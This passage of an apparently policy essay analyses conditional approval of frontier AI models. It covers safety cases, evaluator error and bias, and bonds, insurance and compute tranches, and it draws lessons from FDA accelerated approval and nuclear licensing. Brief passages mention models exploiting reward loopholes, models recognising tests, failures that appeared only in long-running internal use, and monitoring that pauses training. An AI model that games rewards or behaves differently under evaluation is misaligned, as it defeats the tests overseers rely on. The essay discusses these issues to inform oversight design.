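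A reviewer can challenge the case on several grounds. A test result may be wrong. The evidence may be sound but fail to support the claim, as when Northmoor tests its safeguards only in English and concludes that they work in every language. Northmoor may also have overlooked a danger, such as customers passing their access on to someone else. Competent reviewers who agree about the evidence could still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

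That makes a safety case more useful for granting permission than for ending it. To get permission, the developer has to persuade the reviewer. A regulator that later revokes access because it no longer finds the argument convincing is likely to face a long appeal. It can reduce this difficulty by making the failure of each important assumption a separate trigger for action. If Northmoor's case assumes that monitoring catches an attack within an hour, and a drill shows that it takes two days, the terms could require a new case within two weeks and suspend access if none arrives.

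OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would move this review to the training stage. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each rise in capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

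The initial guidelines show what a case might contain. Developers would avoid rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes, use their own partly trained models to attack the isolated environments meant to contain them, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. An auditor could check some of these measures from records, while others depend on a result, such as the share of bad actions that monitoring catches. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express.

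The phrase "before continuing" usefully allows reviews in the middle of a run, like the tranches in Northmoor's terms, since a case approved at the start may become outdated. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model internally. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group.

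By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company names its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership could reject the advisory group's recommendations. These reviews may improve the company's decisions, but a clawback would require someone outside the company to judge the safety case.

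### How test errors affect the penalty

Even an impartial evaluator will sometimes be wrong. In an invented example, 10% of models are unsafe, and a test catches 90% of the unsafe models and clears 95% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results are:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the models that fail the test (45 of 135) are safe, and about 1.2% of those that pass (10 of 865) are unsafe. The test is fairly accurate, but safe models are so much more common than unsafe ones that a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If only 1% of models were unsafe, about 85% of failures would be false alarms.

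The formula used earlier for choosing a default, *qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, also applies after a failed test. The probability *q* that the model is unsafe is now two thirds, so withdrawal is justified if *H*, the harm from leaving an unsafe model in use, is more than half of *D*, the loss from withdrawing a safe one. *D* may be a few weeks of lost business for a suspension, but for permanent revocation it is all the model's future earnings and benefits to users. The same failed test can therefore justify a suspension without justifying permanent revocation.

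During the suspension, another evaluator can repeat the assessment. If its errors are independent of the first evaluator's, about 83 of the 135 models fail again, and only about two of those are safe, so a second failure is much better grounds for permanent revocation than the first. However, nine unsafe models pass the retest, and restoring their access raises the number of unsafe models in use from 10 to 19. Before restoring access, a grantor worried about catastrophic harm might demand a third test or evidence that the developer has fixed the problem.

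Two evaluations of the same model may not be independent. A model that recognises one test may recognise the next, and two evaluators who use the same faulty question will both wrongly fail a safe model. The second evaluator should therefore use different questions and methods from the first.

Permanent revocation is easier to defend when a developer deliberately breaks a rule about its own actions. Whether a developer falsified a log or gave evaluators the wrong model doesn't depend on a noisy measurement, and either act makes the developer's other evidence less credible.

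### Choosing and paying the evaluator

An unsafe model is more likely to pass if the developer can choose among results. Suppose the developer hires three independent evaluators, each with a 10% chance of missing an unsafe model, and submits only the most favourable report. An unsafe model would have a 27% chance of passing. Repeating one test until the model passes has much the same effect, so the terms should limit retests and require every result to reach the regulator.

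The developer can also influence an evaluation by controlling what is published. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that it understood the purpose was to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under a conditional approval, the evaluator should be free to send its full findings to the regulator, even if the public version leaves out trade secrets.

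ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government evaluators, because no independent private market for this work exists yet, and letting approved private firms take over gradually. It doesn't address who should pay. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on one of the tracker's tests, so the relationship evidently didn't guarantee a good score.

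Under a reasonable arrangement, the developer would pay the regulator a fixed fee, and the regulator would choose the evaluator and pay it the same amount whatever the result. The developer would then bear the cost without being the evaluator's client. A regulator can also be biased, especially if the public would blame it for approving a dangerous model but hardly notice if it kept a safe one off the market. The developer should be able to object to an evaluator that works for a competitor, and to appeal a failing report to someone who had no part in choosing the evaluator.

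## When the threat of losing access changes what a developer does

A fair evaluation does not by itself make a developer meet a safety requirement. A developer that cares only about money will meet it if doing so costs less than the penalties it expects for a breach. Simple algebra shows how large those penalties must be.

### The compliance inequality

Six quantities matter:

- *c* is what the developer spends to meet the requirement, including income it loses through delay.
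- *p* is the probability that the grantor detects a breach.
- *q* is the probability that the grantor withdraws access once it has detected a breach. (In the earlier formula for choosing a default, *q* stood for the chance that the developer had failed the requirement.)
- *V* is the value to the developer of continued access.
- *K* is its retained value, the part of *V* that survives withdrawal, such as trained weights.
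- *B* is a performance bond, which the developer deposits in advance and forfeits if the grantor detects a breach.

A developer that complies ends up with *V* − *c* and gets its bond back. One that doesn't comply loses *V* − *K* with probability *pq*, and loses the bond with probability *p*. It therefore complies if

*c* < *pq*(*V* − *K*) + *pB*.

Suppose meeting the requirement costs $400 million, *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.25, *V* is $3 billion and *K* is $1 billion. Without a bond, the expected loss from a breach is 0.6 × 0.25 × $2 billion, or $300 million, so the developer doesn't comply. A $200 million bond adds 0.6 × $200 million, which raises the expected loss to $420 million, so the developer complies.

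The grantor could also get compliance by changing any one of the other terms:

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| More credible withdrawal (*q*) | 0.25 | above one third |
| Better detection (*p*) | 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Less retained value (*K*) | $1 billion | below $333 million |
| A bond (*B*) | none | above $167 million |

If *K* equals *V*, the developer already has everything it wanted, and even certain withdrawal has no effect on it.

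The inequality assumes that a compliant developer never fails a test. If it has a 5% chance of failing wrongly, complying lowers its risk of being penalized from 60% to 5% rather than to zero. The right-hand side becomes (0.6 − 0.05) × ($500 million + $200 million), or $385 million. The $200 million bond is then too small, and the grantor needs one of about $227 million. More accurate tests can therefore partly substitute for larger penalties.

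Developers also have their own reasons to avoid an accident. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) presents an economic model of irreversible research, and in one version the firm bears a fraction of the harm from an unsafe technology. The larger that fraction, the more of *c* the developer would spend without any threat of losing access.

### Why the grantor may not follow through

The value of *q* depends on what the grantor will want to do after it finds a breach. A grantor that weighs the harm avoided against the disruption to users will withdraw access only if the harm avoided is greater.

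Suppose that nobody knows in advance how serious a breach will look. The grantor's estimate of the harm avoided could be anything from zero to $4 billion, with every value equally likely. Disruption would cost $1 billion at launch, and this grows by a third of a billion dollars each month as more customers come to depend on the model. With *p* and *V* − *K* unchanged and no bond, the threat weakens like this:

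| Months after launch | Cost of disruption | *q* | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.75 | $900 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | 0.50 | $600 million |
| 5 | $2.67 billion | 0.33 | $400 million |
| 6 | $3 billion | 0.25 | $300 million |
| 9 | $4 billion | 0 | $0 |

A $400 million requirement due in the third month gets done, but the same requirement due in the sixth month doesn't.

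The developer's growing income, however, gives it more reason to comply. If *V* − *K* had grown from $2 billion to over $2.67 billion by the sixth month, the developer would still comply. By the ninth month no amount of growth helps, because the developer no longer believes that withdrawal will happen. The developer can also speed up the decline in *q* by signing up hospitals and government agencies early, which are hard to cut off. For similar reasons, some drugs have stayed on sale long after their makers missed the follow-up trials. But *q* need not fall to zero for a popular product, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

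Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and if people believed it would never build dams to protect them, they would stay away. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the government then builds the dams.

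The government in this story reasons well and looks ahead, but its choice comes too late to change what people have already done. They acted on what they expected it to choose, and a government that picks the best action afterwards leaves that earlier influence out of its calculation. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a widely used model is in the same position. Withdrawal would have been useful mainly as a threat to get the developer to do the safety work, and the developer has already decided not to do it.

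Kydland and Prescott recommend simple, easily understood rules, so that any departure is obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for instance, that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after two years. A two-year delay could outlast a frontier model's time on the market, but a legislature could get a similar effect by applying any relaxation of the rules only to approvals granted after the change. The emergency exception is the weak point, because a government under pressure from a model's users may well call the disruption to them an emergency.

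Patents show that governments can keep such rules. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be more efficient, but Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would take that policy seriously. Governments instead decide in advance how long protection should last, and they have a strong reason to keep that promise because breaking it would discourage future inventors. A regulator that expects to approve many more models has a similar reason to be strict with the first.

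The economist János Kornai studied what happens when governments repeatedly give way. A firm has a soft budget constraint when it can spend more than it earns because someone else, typically the state, will cover the difference. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) lists subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit as forms of rescue, and argues that the constraint gets softer as the firm thinks rescue more likely. Extending a safety deadline is also a rescue, though no money changes hands. A *q* of 0.25 means the developer sees a 75% chance of rescue.

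According to Kornai's later study, *Soft budget constraint*, single bailouts do not by themselves cause the problem. One extension with a convincing public reason, such as an evaluator's illness, may therefore do little damage. The danger is a pattern of extensions that developers learn to expect. This expectation can spread, since a developer that sees its rival get three extensions will lower its own estimate of *q*.

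Some formal models of AI regulation assume enforcement, while others treat it as a choice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) assumes strict penalties for falling below a safety threshold, yet finds that weak regulation can still backfire, for instance when it applies to companies that build applications on a general-purpose model. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) comes closer to the grantor's problem. In its game, developers choose whether to comply, regulators whether to enforce, and users whether to trust the system. A developer that doesn't comply is penalized only if the regulator enforces, so one version gives regulators their own incentives.

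### Penalties larger than the developer can pay

A grantor that is unwilling to withdraw access might threaten a large fine instead. The judgment-proof problem limits this threat. It arises when someone who causes harm can't pay for all of it. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose no more than it owns. It may also spend too little on making the plant safe.

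Suppose the grantor adds a $1 billion fine to the original example without a bond. If it could collect the full amount, the expected loss from a breach would rise from $300 million to $900 million. But most of the developer's retained value may be know-how and algorithms that a court can't easily sell. If only $150 million is collectable, the fine adds just $90 million, and the total expected loss of $390 million is less than the cost of compliance. Withdrawing access further reduces what the grantor can collect, since it cuts off income the developer would have used to pay the fine.

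In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many startups probably couldn't, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors stayed calm. These judgements are based on finances from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown far larger since.

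The standard account of the problem also covers only a company's current assets. Trout objects that it ignores future profits and the privileges a company would lose in bankruptcy. This suggests an advantage of withdrawing access over imposing a fine. A startup with little cash may care a great deal about next year's access to chips or customers, and the grantor can threaten to withdraw that access even when the startup has no money to pay a fine.

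### Lapse and tranches

If the approval lapses unless renewed, *q* becomes the probability that the grantor doesn't extend it. The developer in the original example would comply if it thought the chance of an extension was below two thirds. Lapse can also raise *p* when renewal requires a passing report, because the grantor no longer has to discover a breach and the developer avoids detection only if the evaluator wrongly passes it. With a test that catches 90% of failures, the expected loss rises to $450 million even if *q* stays at 0.25.

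Letting access expire on a set date, however, is no less disruptive than revoking it, and users will ask for an extension as loudly as they would have opposed a revocation. An early date helps because fewer people depend on the model by then, but it leaves less time for testing and makes a compliant developer more likely to lose access over a late report. A cautious developer might respond by not releasing a useful model at all.

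Releasing compute in tranches addresses the grantor's reluctance more directly. Suppose the last tranche is worth $1.5 billion to the developer. Nobody yet uses the model it would produce, so the grantor might withhold the tranche in 80% of detected breaches. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 0.8 × $1.5 billion, or $720 million, far more than the cost of compliance. Nothing is subtracted for retained value, because the developer never receives the tranche.

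Dividing the compute into too many tranches can weaken the threat of withholding it. If the grantor splits it into ten tranches worth $300 million each, withholding one costs the developer only $144 million on average. The terms should therefore block all later tranches until the developer meets the requirement. After the last tranche, enforcing any remaining duty, such as monitoring for misuse, depends on a bond or on the less credible threat of withdrawing access already granted.

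Recent economic theory gives some support to controlling the next step. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how quickly to scale up a potentially harmful technology. The firm can't reverse an increase in scale. It learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting, and may know more than the regulator. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both.

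The policy they favour is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. It guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever the firm learns privately and across a broad range of the firm's preferences. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, because each cap is set at the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Other policies can fail because the regulator loses the incentive to follow through as the technology grows.

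This supports the case for tranches but leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm that exceeds the cap faces an infinite penalty, which amounts to assuming perfect detection and enforcement. The regulator in the model also wants what society wants, while a real one may release the next tranche to please a popular company or keep up with a foreign rival.

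A grantor could also make the penalty smaller and so easier to impose. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a licence that could cap the price a provider may charge according to the evidence about its model. A provider with weak evidence might have to sell cheaply, but its customers would keep their service. The scheme relies on providers responding rationally to what they expect to earn. A price cap might have little effect on a developer that already sells below cost to win users.

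### Performance bonds

A bond solves two of the problems above. The grantor already holds the money, so it doesn't matter whether the developer could pay later, and keeping the money doesn't interrupt anyone's service. This makes forfeiture more credible than withdrawal, but the inequality assumes that forfeiture is certain. If the grantor would keep the bond in only half of detected breaches, a $200 million bond adds $60 million to the expected loss instead of $120 million, and the developer again prefers not to comply.

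The bond must also be much larger when nobody believes that the grantor will withdraw access, because it is the only deterrent left. *B* then has to exceed *c*/*p*, which is about $667 million in the example.

Compliant developers bear part of the cost. A company that pays 10% a year for capital spends $20 million to lock up $200 million for a year, even if it gets all of it back. A startup that pays 25% spends $50 million, and one that can't raise the money is shut out, however careful it would have been. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds the same drawback in rules that require people to have enough assets before they can take part in an activity. Such rules keep out some of the people with the least reason to be careful, but also some whose participation would do more good than harm.

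In that analysis, the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm that a participant could cause. Someone whose assets fall just short of that harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding them gains almost nothing and loses the benefits of their activity. The analysis concerns individuals, although Shavell expects many of the conclusions to carry over to firms. For AI, it suggests basing the bond on the cost of the requirement and the chance of detection, not on the worst imaginable catastrophe. A bond large enough to cover such a catastrophe would favour the richest developers without necessarily making them safer.

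A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds for its own budget has a reason to find breaches. The money should go elsewhere, and an appeal tribunal should be able to order its return.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could let a developer without much cash take part. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would cover harm to others up to a limit. Suppose meeting the safety requirement cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 4% to 2%. An insurer that charges the average loss would reduce the premium from $400 million to $200 million. This saving and the $300 million expected loss from withdrawal are together enough to make the developer comply.

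Taking care lowers a developer's premium only if the insurer can see what the developer does. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes care, and the insurer bears the losses. Shavell's 2005 paper adds that paying the premium leaves a person with less to lose. Someone with $100,000 who pays $10,000 for cover has only $90,000 at stake. When insurers can't observe care, requiring insurance may be worse than simply requiring assets. Insurers would face the same evaluation problems as regulators.

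Cover for the worst accidents is also scarce. Trout notes that existing policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. He proposes mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Members would have a financial reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But they would also be competitors, and could use the insurer's standards to keep out new entrants. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

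### Liability of named officers

Penalties on a company may not affect the person who decides to skip the safety work. An executive might earn a large bonus for an early launch and leave before the company loses access. The access terms could require a named officer to certify that the developer has met the safety requirements, with personal penalties for a false statement.

A fine does little to deter an officer if the company reimburses it or pays a higher salary to cover the risk. Prison is harder to shift to the company. Shavell's 1986 paper suggests that fear of prison could influence people with too few assets to be deterred by liability, but adds that criminal punishment is costly for society to impose. Like permanent revocation, prison is easier to defend as a response to deliberate deception than to a failed test.

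Officers may try to avoid learning about safety problems. If a written warning about weak safeguards could later be used to convict them, they may discourage staff from writing one, which lowers *p*. Protecting whistleblowers and giving officers a legal defence if they report problems promptly would reduce that risk, though some capable people would still refuse the job.

### Racing against other developers

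Competition can make a penalty too small even if it was large enough when the grantor set it, because *c* includes the cost of delay. Suppose the $400 million consists of $100 million for the safety work and three months' delay at $100 million a month. If a rival is about to launch and each month of delay now costs $200 million, *c* rises to $700 million. The grantor would then need a bond of about $667 million instead of $200 million.

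Holding every competitor to the same requirement reduces this pressure. If delay costs only $50 million a month because the rival has to wait too, *c* falls to $250 million, and the developer complies without any bond. A single government can arrange this only for the developers it controls.

Trout considers the race a more serious distortion than the judgment-proof problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. This is intuition rather than evidence, but it fits how heads of AI companies describe the stakes. A developer that expects an enormous prize places a very high value on access, which should make the threat of losing it stronger. But the threat works only if the developer needs lasting access to win. If six months of compute would be enough to train the decisive model,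 *K* rises almost as fast as *V*, and the size of the prize gives the grantor no extra leverage.

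## How conditional approval has worked for drugs and nuclear plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved drugs conditionally since 1992. Its records show how often companies miss the deadlines they accepted and how often a drug leaves the market afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter. It lets a company build an entire reactor but doesn't let it load fuel until the reactor passes a list of checks.

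### Approval on a surrogate measure

For ordinary approval, a company must show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For serious illnesses that lack good treatments, FDA can instead grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure, a sign that doctors can observe sooner and that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives the example of a drug that shrinks tumours. FDA can approve the drug before anyone knows whether patients live longer, but the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out. FDA's main drug centre approved 307 drugs this way between 1992 and 2023. Neither Congress nor FDA has defined how strong the evidence must be to count as "reasonably likely".

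The drug maker must show the surrogate result before approval (a condition precedent) and confirm the benefit in a trial afterward (a condition subsequent). If the trial fails, FDA "may" withdraw the approval under the law but is not required to, so the drug stays on sale until the agency acts.

When an approval lasts until someone revokes it, the company has little reason to finish its trial quickly. If it privately doubts that its drug works, it gains from every month of delay.

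### The Makena trial

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had given birth too early before. The main evidence for it was a trial published in 2003. According to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, 36.3% of the women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, against 54.9% of those who received a placebo. The benefit looked so clear that the monitors stopped the trial early. But the trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, which was the benefit that mattered.

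FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011 and required a second trial to verify its benefit. The inspector general later identified it as one of three drugs, out of 24 examined, that FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

*17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) reported the second trial, which enrolled 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries. Two thirds received weekly injections of the hormone and one third received a placebo, and neither the women nor their doctors knew who was in which group. The hormone did not improve either of the trial's two main outcomes, which were birth before 35 weeks and a combined measure of death and serious illness in newborns.

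| Outcome | Hormone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Death or serious illness in the newborn | 5.6% | 5.0% |

The trial took almost nine years, from November 2009 to October 2018. Many American doctors were already prescribing the hormone when the trial began and had little interest in a study that gave a third of their patients a placebo. Few if any major US medical centres took part. About three quarters of the women came from outside the United States, most of them from Russia and Ukraine. The trial also passed through several owners, and two research contractors ran it at different times. Because FDA required a complete trial, the designers included no rule for stopping early if the drug seemed not to work.

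Early approval probably damaged the evidence as well as delaying it. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that doctors steered the women at highest risk towards guaranteed treatment rather than a trial where they might receive a placebo, which left the trial with lower-risk pregnancies. The designers had expected about 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks, but only 11.5% did. At that rate, the trial would have needed about 3,600 women to measure the effect on early births reliably, and 6,000 to measure the effect on newborns' health. Blackwell and colleagues therefore called the result inconclusive. The drug's maker had funded the study and employed several of these researchers.

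FDA staff replied that the second trial was nearly four times the size of the first, and that they found no effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The wording of the condition also helped them, because it required the company to verify a benefit, so FDA didn't have to prove that the drug was useless. One outside adviser abstained from a vote on whether the evidence showed that the drug was effective, because nobody had shown that it was ineffective either. If the burden of proof had been on FDA, that doubt might have kept Makena on sale.

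An AI regulator could face a similar problem with some of its evidence. A trial testing whether a model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen needs a comparison group without access to such a model, and that group becomes harder to recruit once such models are widely available.

### Four and a half years from result to withdrawal

Makena stayed on the market for another 54 months after the trial's last visit.

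| Period | Months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to October 2019 | 12 | The researchers analysed and published the results. |
| October 2019 to October 2020 | 12 | FDA staff reviewed the evidence and proposed withdrawal. |
| October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 | The maker asked for a hearing and extra time to submit data, and FDA eventually agreed to hold one. |
| August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 | The two sides argued over documents and procedure while FDA assembled a panel of advisers. |
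| October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 | FDA held the hearing, received a report and written arguments, and decided. |

Some of this came from ordinary administrative problems. The FDA's acting commissioner had worked on the drug earlier and withdrew from the case, so another official had to take over. Witten, who presided over the hearing, spent more than a year settling disputes about which documents the company could see and what questions the advisers would answer. She also consulted both sides about the expertise the panel needed and asked professional societies for nominations.

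All 15 voting members of the panel agreed that the trial had not verified a benefit, a conclusion the company accepted. Thirteen said that the evidence as a whole did not show Makena to be effective, and 14 opposed leaving it on the market while the company ran another trial.

The company's best arguments were about the patients who would lose access. No other approved drug had the same use, and preterm birth is more common among Black women. Obstetricians quoted in RAPS (2020), a trade publication for regulatory specialists, warned that withdrawal would leave a vulnerable group with "absolutely no available therapeutic option". Several panel members answered that an unmet need doesn't justify selling a drug nobody has shown to work. The company also argued that a new trial would be easier if Makena stayed on sale. The panel's patient representative disagreed because she would have found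 a way to buy the drug rather than risk getting a placebo in a trial. But another member feared that withdrawal would make women distrust the drug and avoid the trial.

By then Covis, Makena's last owner, was willing to withdraw the drug voluntarily but wanted a 21-week wind-down, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. FDA instead withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023, effective immediately. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* says that doctors might still use the stock they had, and that pharmacies could prepare versions of the drug under certain conditions. The withdrawal didn't reclaim any income from twelve years of sales.

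Makena's popularity didn't prevent its withdrawal, but the delay weakened the penalty. A developer that expects withdrawal to take four and a half years will count on keeping the income from those years, whatever the regulator finally decides.

### How often drugs keep, convert or lose their approval

Makena was an unusually contested case. For cancer drugs, the best summary is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff. It followed 46 accelerated approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one drug and one use. After more than five years, the drug had shown a clinical benefit in 43% of cases, according to OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*. In another 41%, the drug had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and the remaining 15% had no results yet.

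Approval was withdrawn for only 22% of the pairs, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024), and another 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years. That leaves about 63%, or 29 pairs, that FDA had converted to regular approval. Only 20 pairs had shown a clinical benefit, so FDA must have converted at least nine without one.

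Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) suggests how this happened. Across a larger group of drugs in the same study, 60% of conversions to regular approval relied on surrogate measures. FDA had asked for proof that a surrogate predicted real benefit, then often accepted more surrogate evidence as that proof. Some of those decisions may have been medically sensible, but they show that a regulator can relax a requirement without extending a deadline. An AI approval carries the same risk if it doesn't specify what evidence the regulator will accept.

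AACR also reports that the time to withdrawal for unsuccessful drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years over the period. This drop probably overstates the improvement. A drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by 2024, so the data for drugs approved that year can include only the faster withdrawals.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the most complete count of late trials. Of the 278 applications to which FDA's main drug centre had granted accelerated approval through the end of 2021, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the two largest US public health insurance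 programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

The share of late trials depends heavily on what one counts. The 35 overdue applications make up 13% of all approvals but 34% of those with unfinished trials. A separate study, described by HCPLive, counted only trials that companies had finished or owed by September 2021, and 54 of those 100 were late. That figure is the most useful measure of whether companies meet deadlines, because it leaves out trials that were not yet due. Half of the late trials had finished by September 2021, typically about a year after the deadline, so many companies did eventually comply.

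Changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership caused many of the delays, according to BioPharma Dive. Makena had both problems. An AI developer would probably face changing standards more often, because a test designed for today's threats may be out of date before the deadline.

By 2022, companies or FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals, and half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021. A credible threat from the regulator may persuade a company to withdraw a drug voluntarily, without a hearing like Makena's.

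None of this shows that accelerated approval harms patients overall. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that, for most of the drugs studied, patients with solid tumours did better than those on existing treatments. Most of the researchers worked for the drug company Genentech, and comparisons outside a randomised trial can mislead if healthier patients receive the newer drug. Still, a fair test of conditional approval has to compare the harm and expense of the drugs that failed with the gains for people who benefited years earlier than they otherwise would have.

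### The 2022 reform

On 29 December 2022, Congress gave FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must also report their progress every six months, as RAPS notes. The new procedure didn't apply to Makena, because FDA had proposed withdrawing its approval before the law passed.

Starting the trial before approval helps with recruitment, because patients who can't yet buy the drug have more reason to enrol. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies completed confirmatory trials faster when they had begun them before approval. But it also found faster completion for drugs with larger benefits. Companies that expect good results may both start early and finish quickly, so forcing a reluctant company to start early might have a smaller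 effect. Makena's trial enrolled its first patient 15 months before approval but still took until 2018, largely because doctors could already prescribe the hormone.

There is still little evidence of the reform's effect. The best-known early case is Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug whose maker appealed against withdrawal under the new procedure, as Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* mentions. FDA staff proposed the withdrawal in July 2023 and the agency made its final decision in February 2024, about seven months later, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so few patients stood to lose access, and the case is weak evidence of how FDA would handle a popular drug.

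The reform also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep decisions consistent. The council met twice in 2023, and FDA published a one-page report on its work that year. The inspector general recommended that FDA specify which applications should go to the council, and FDA declined.

### Europe's one-year authorisation

The European Union appears to use the opposite default. Its conditional marketing authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it. The authorisation lists the studies the company must still complete, so regulators can check progress at each renewal. Once the company has proved the drug's benefit, it can obtain a standard authorisation.

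This resembles the lapse described earlier, except that if the company applies for renewal on time, the authorisation stays valid until the European Commission decides. The drug therefore remains on sale if the regulator does nothing, much as it does in the United States. The authorisation ends automatically only if the company fails to apply on time.

The outcomes don't suggest that annual expiry made European regulators stricter. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the Commission, reviewed the scheme's first ten years and counted 30 conditional authorisations. The Commission had converted 11 to standard authorisations, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none. The American figure of 13% withdrawn isn't directly comparable because it covers three decades and a different mix of drugs.

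The cancer drug Blenrep allows a closer comparison because US and European regulators both approved it conditionally in 2020 and both had to respond when the same trial failed in November 2022. Within weeks, the FDA asked the maker to withdraw the drug, and the maker agreed. European advisers recommended against renewal in September 2023, and the European Commission did not end the authorisation until early 2024.

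Translarna, a treatment for a rare muscle disease, kept its authorisation much longer. The Commission authorised it in 2014 and kept renewing the authorisation for years while the company tried to confirm that the drug worked. In September 2023, the agency's advisers recommended against another renewal. The company asked for a re-examination, and the Commission later sent the matter back for further consideration. Translarna remained authorised until March 2025.

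Annual renewal still has some value because it makes the company report regularly and makes it harder for a regulator to forget an overdue study. But it changes the default only if the permission ends whenever the regulator fails to renew it in time.

### Building a reactor before permission to run it

A US combined nuclear licence authorises the construction and operation of a reactor. Before 1989, American builders needed a construction permit and then a separate operating licence, and could finish a plant without knowing whether they would be allowed to run it. The combined licence settles most safety questions in advance. It lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with a standard for passing, and the builder may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that the reactor meets every standard.

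With this list, the builder knows from the start what it must prove, and the NRC generally can't add a test just because it has changed its mind. Anyone who wants a hearing before the plant starts must give specific reasons to think the plant has failed, or will fail, one of the listed standards. In the terms used for AI approvals, the licence allows construction at once but makes every safety test a condition precedent to operation.

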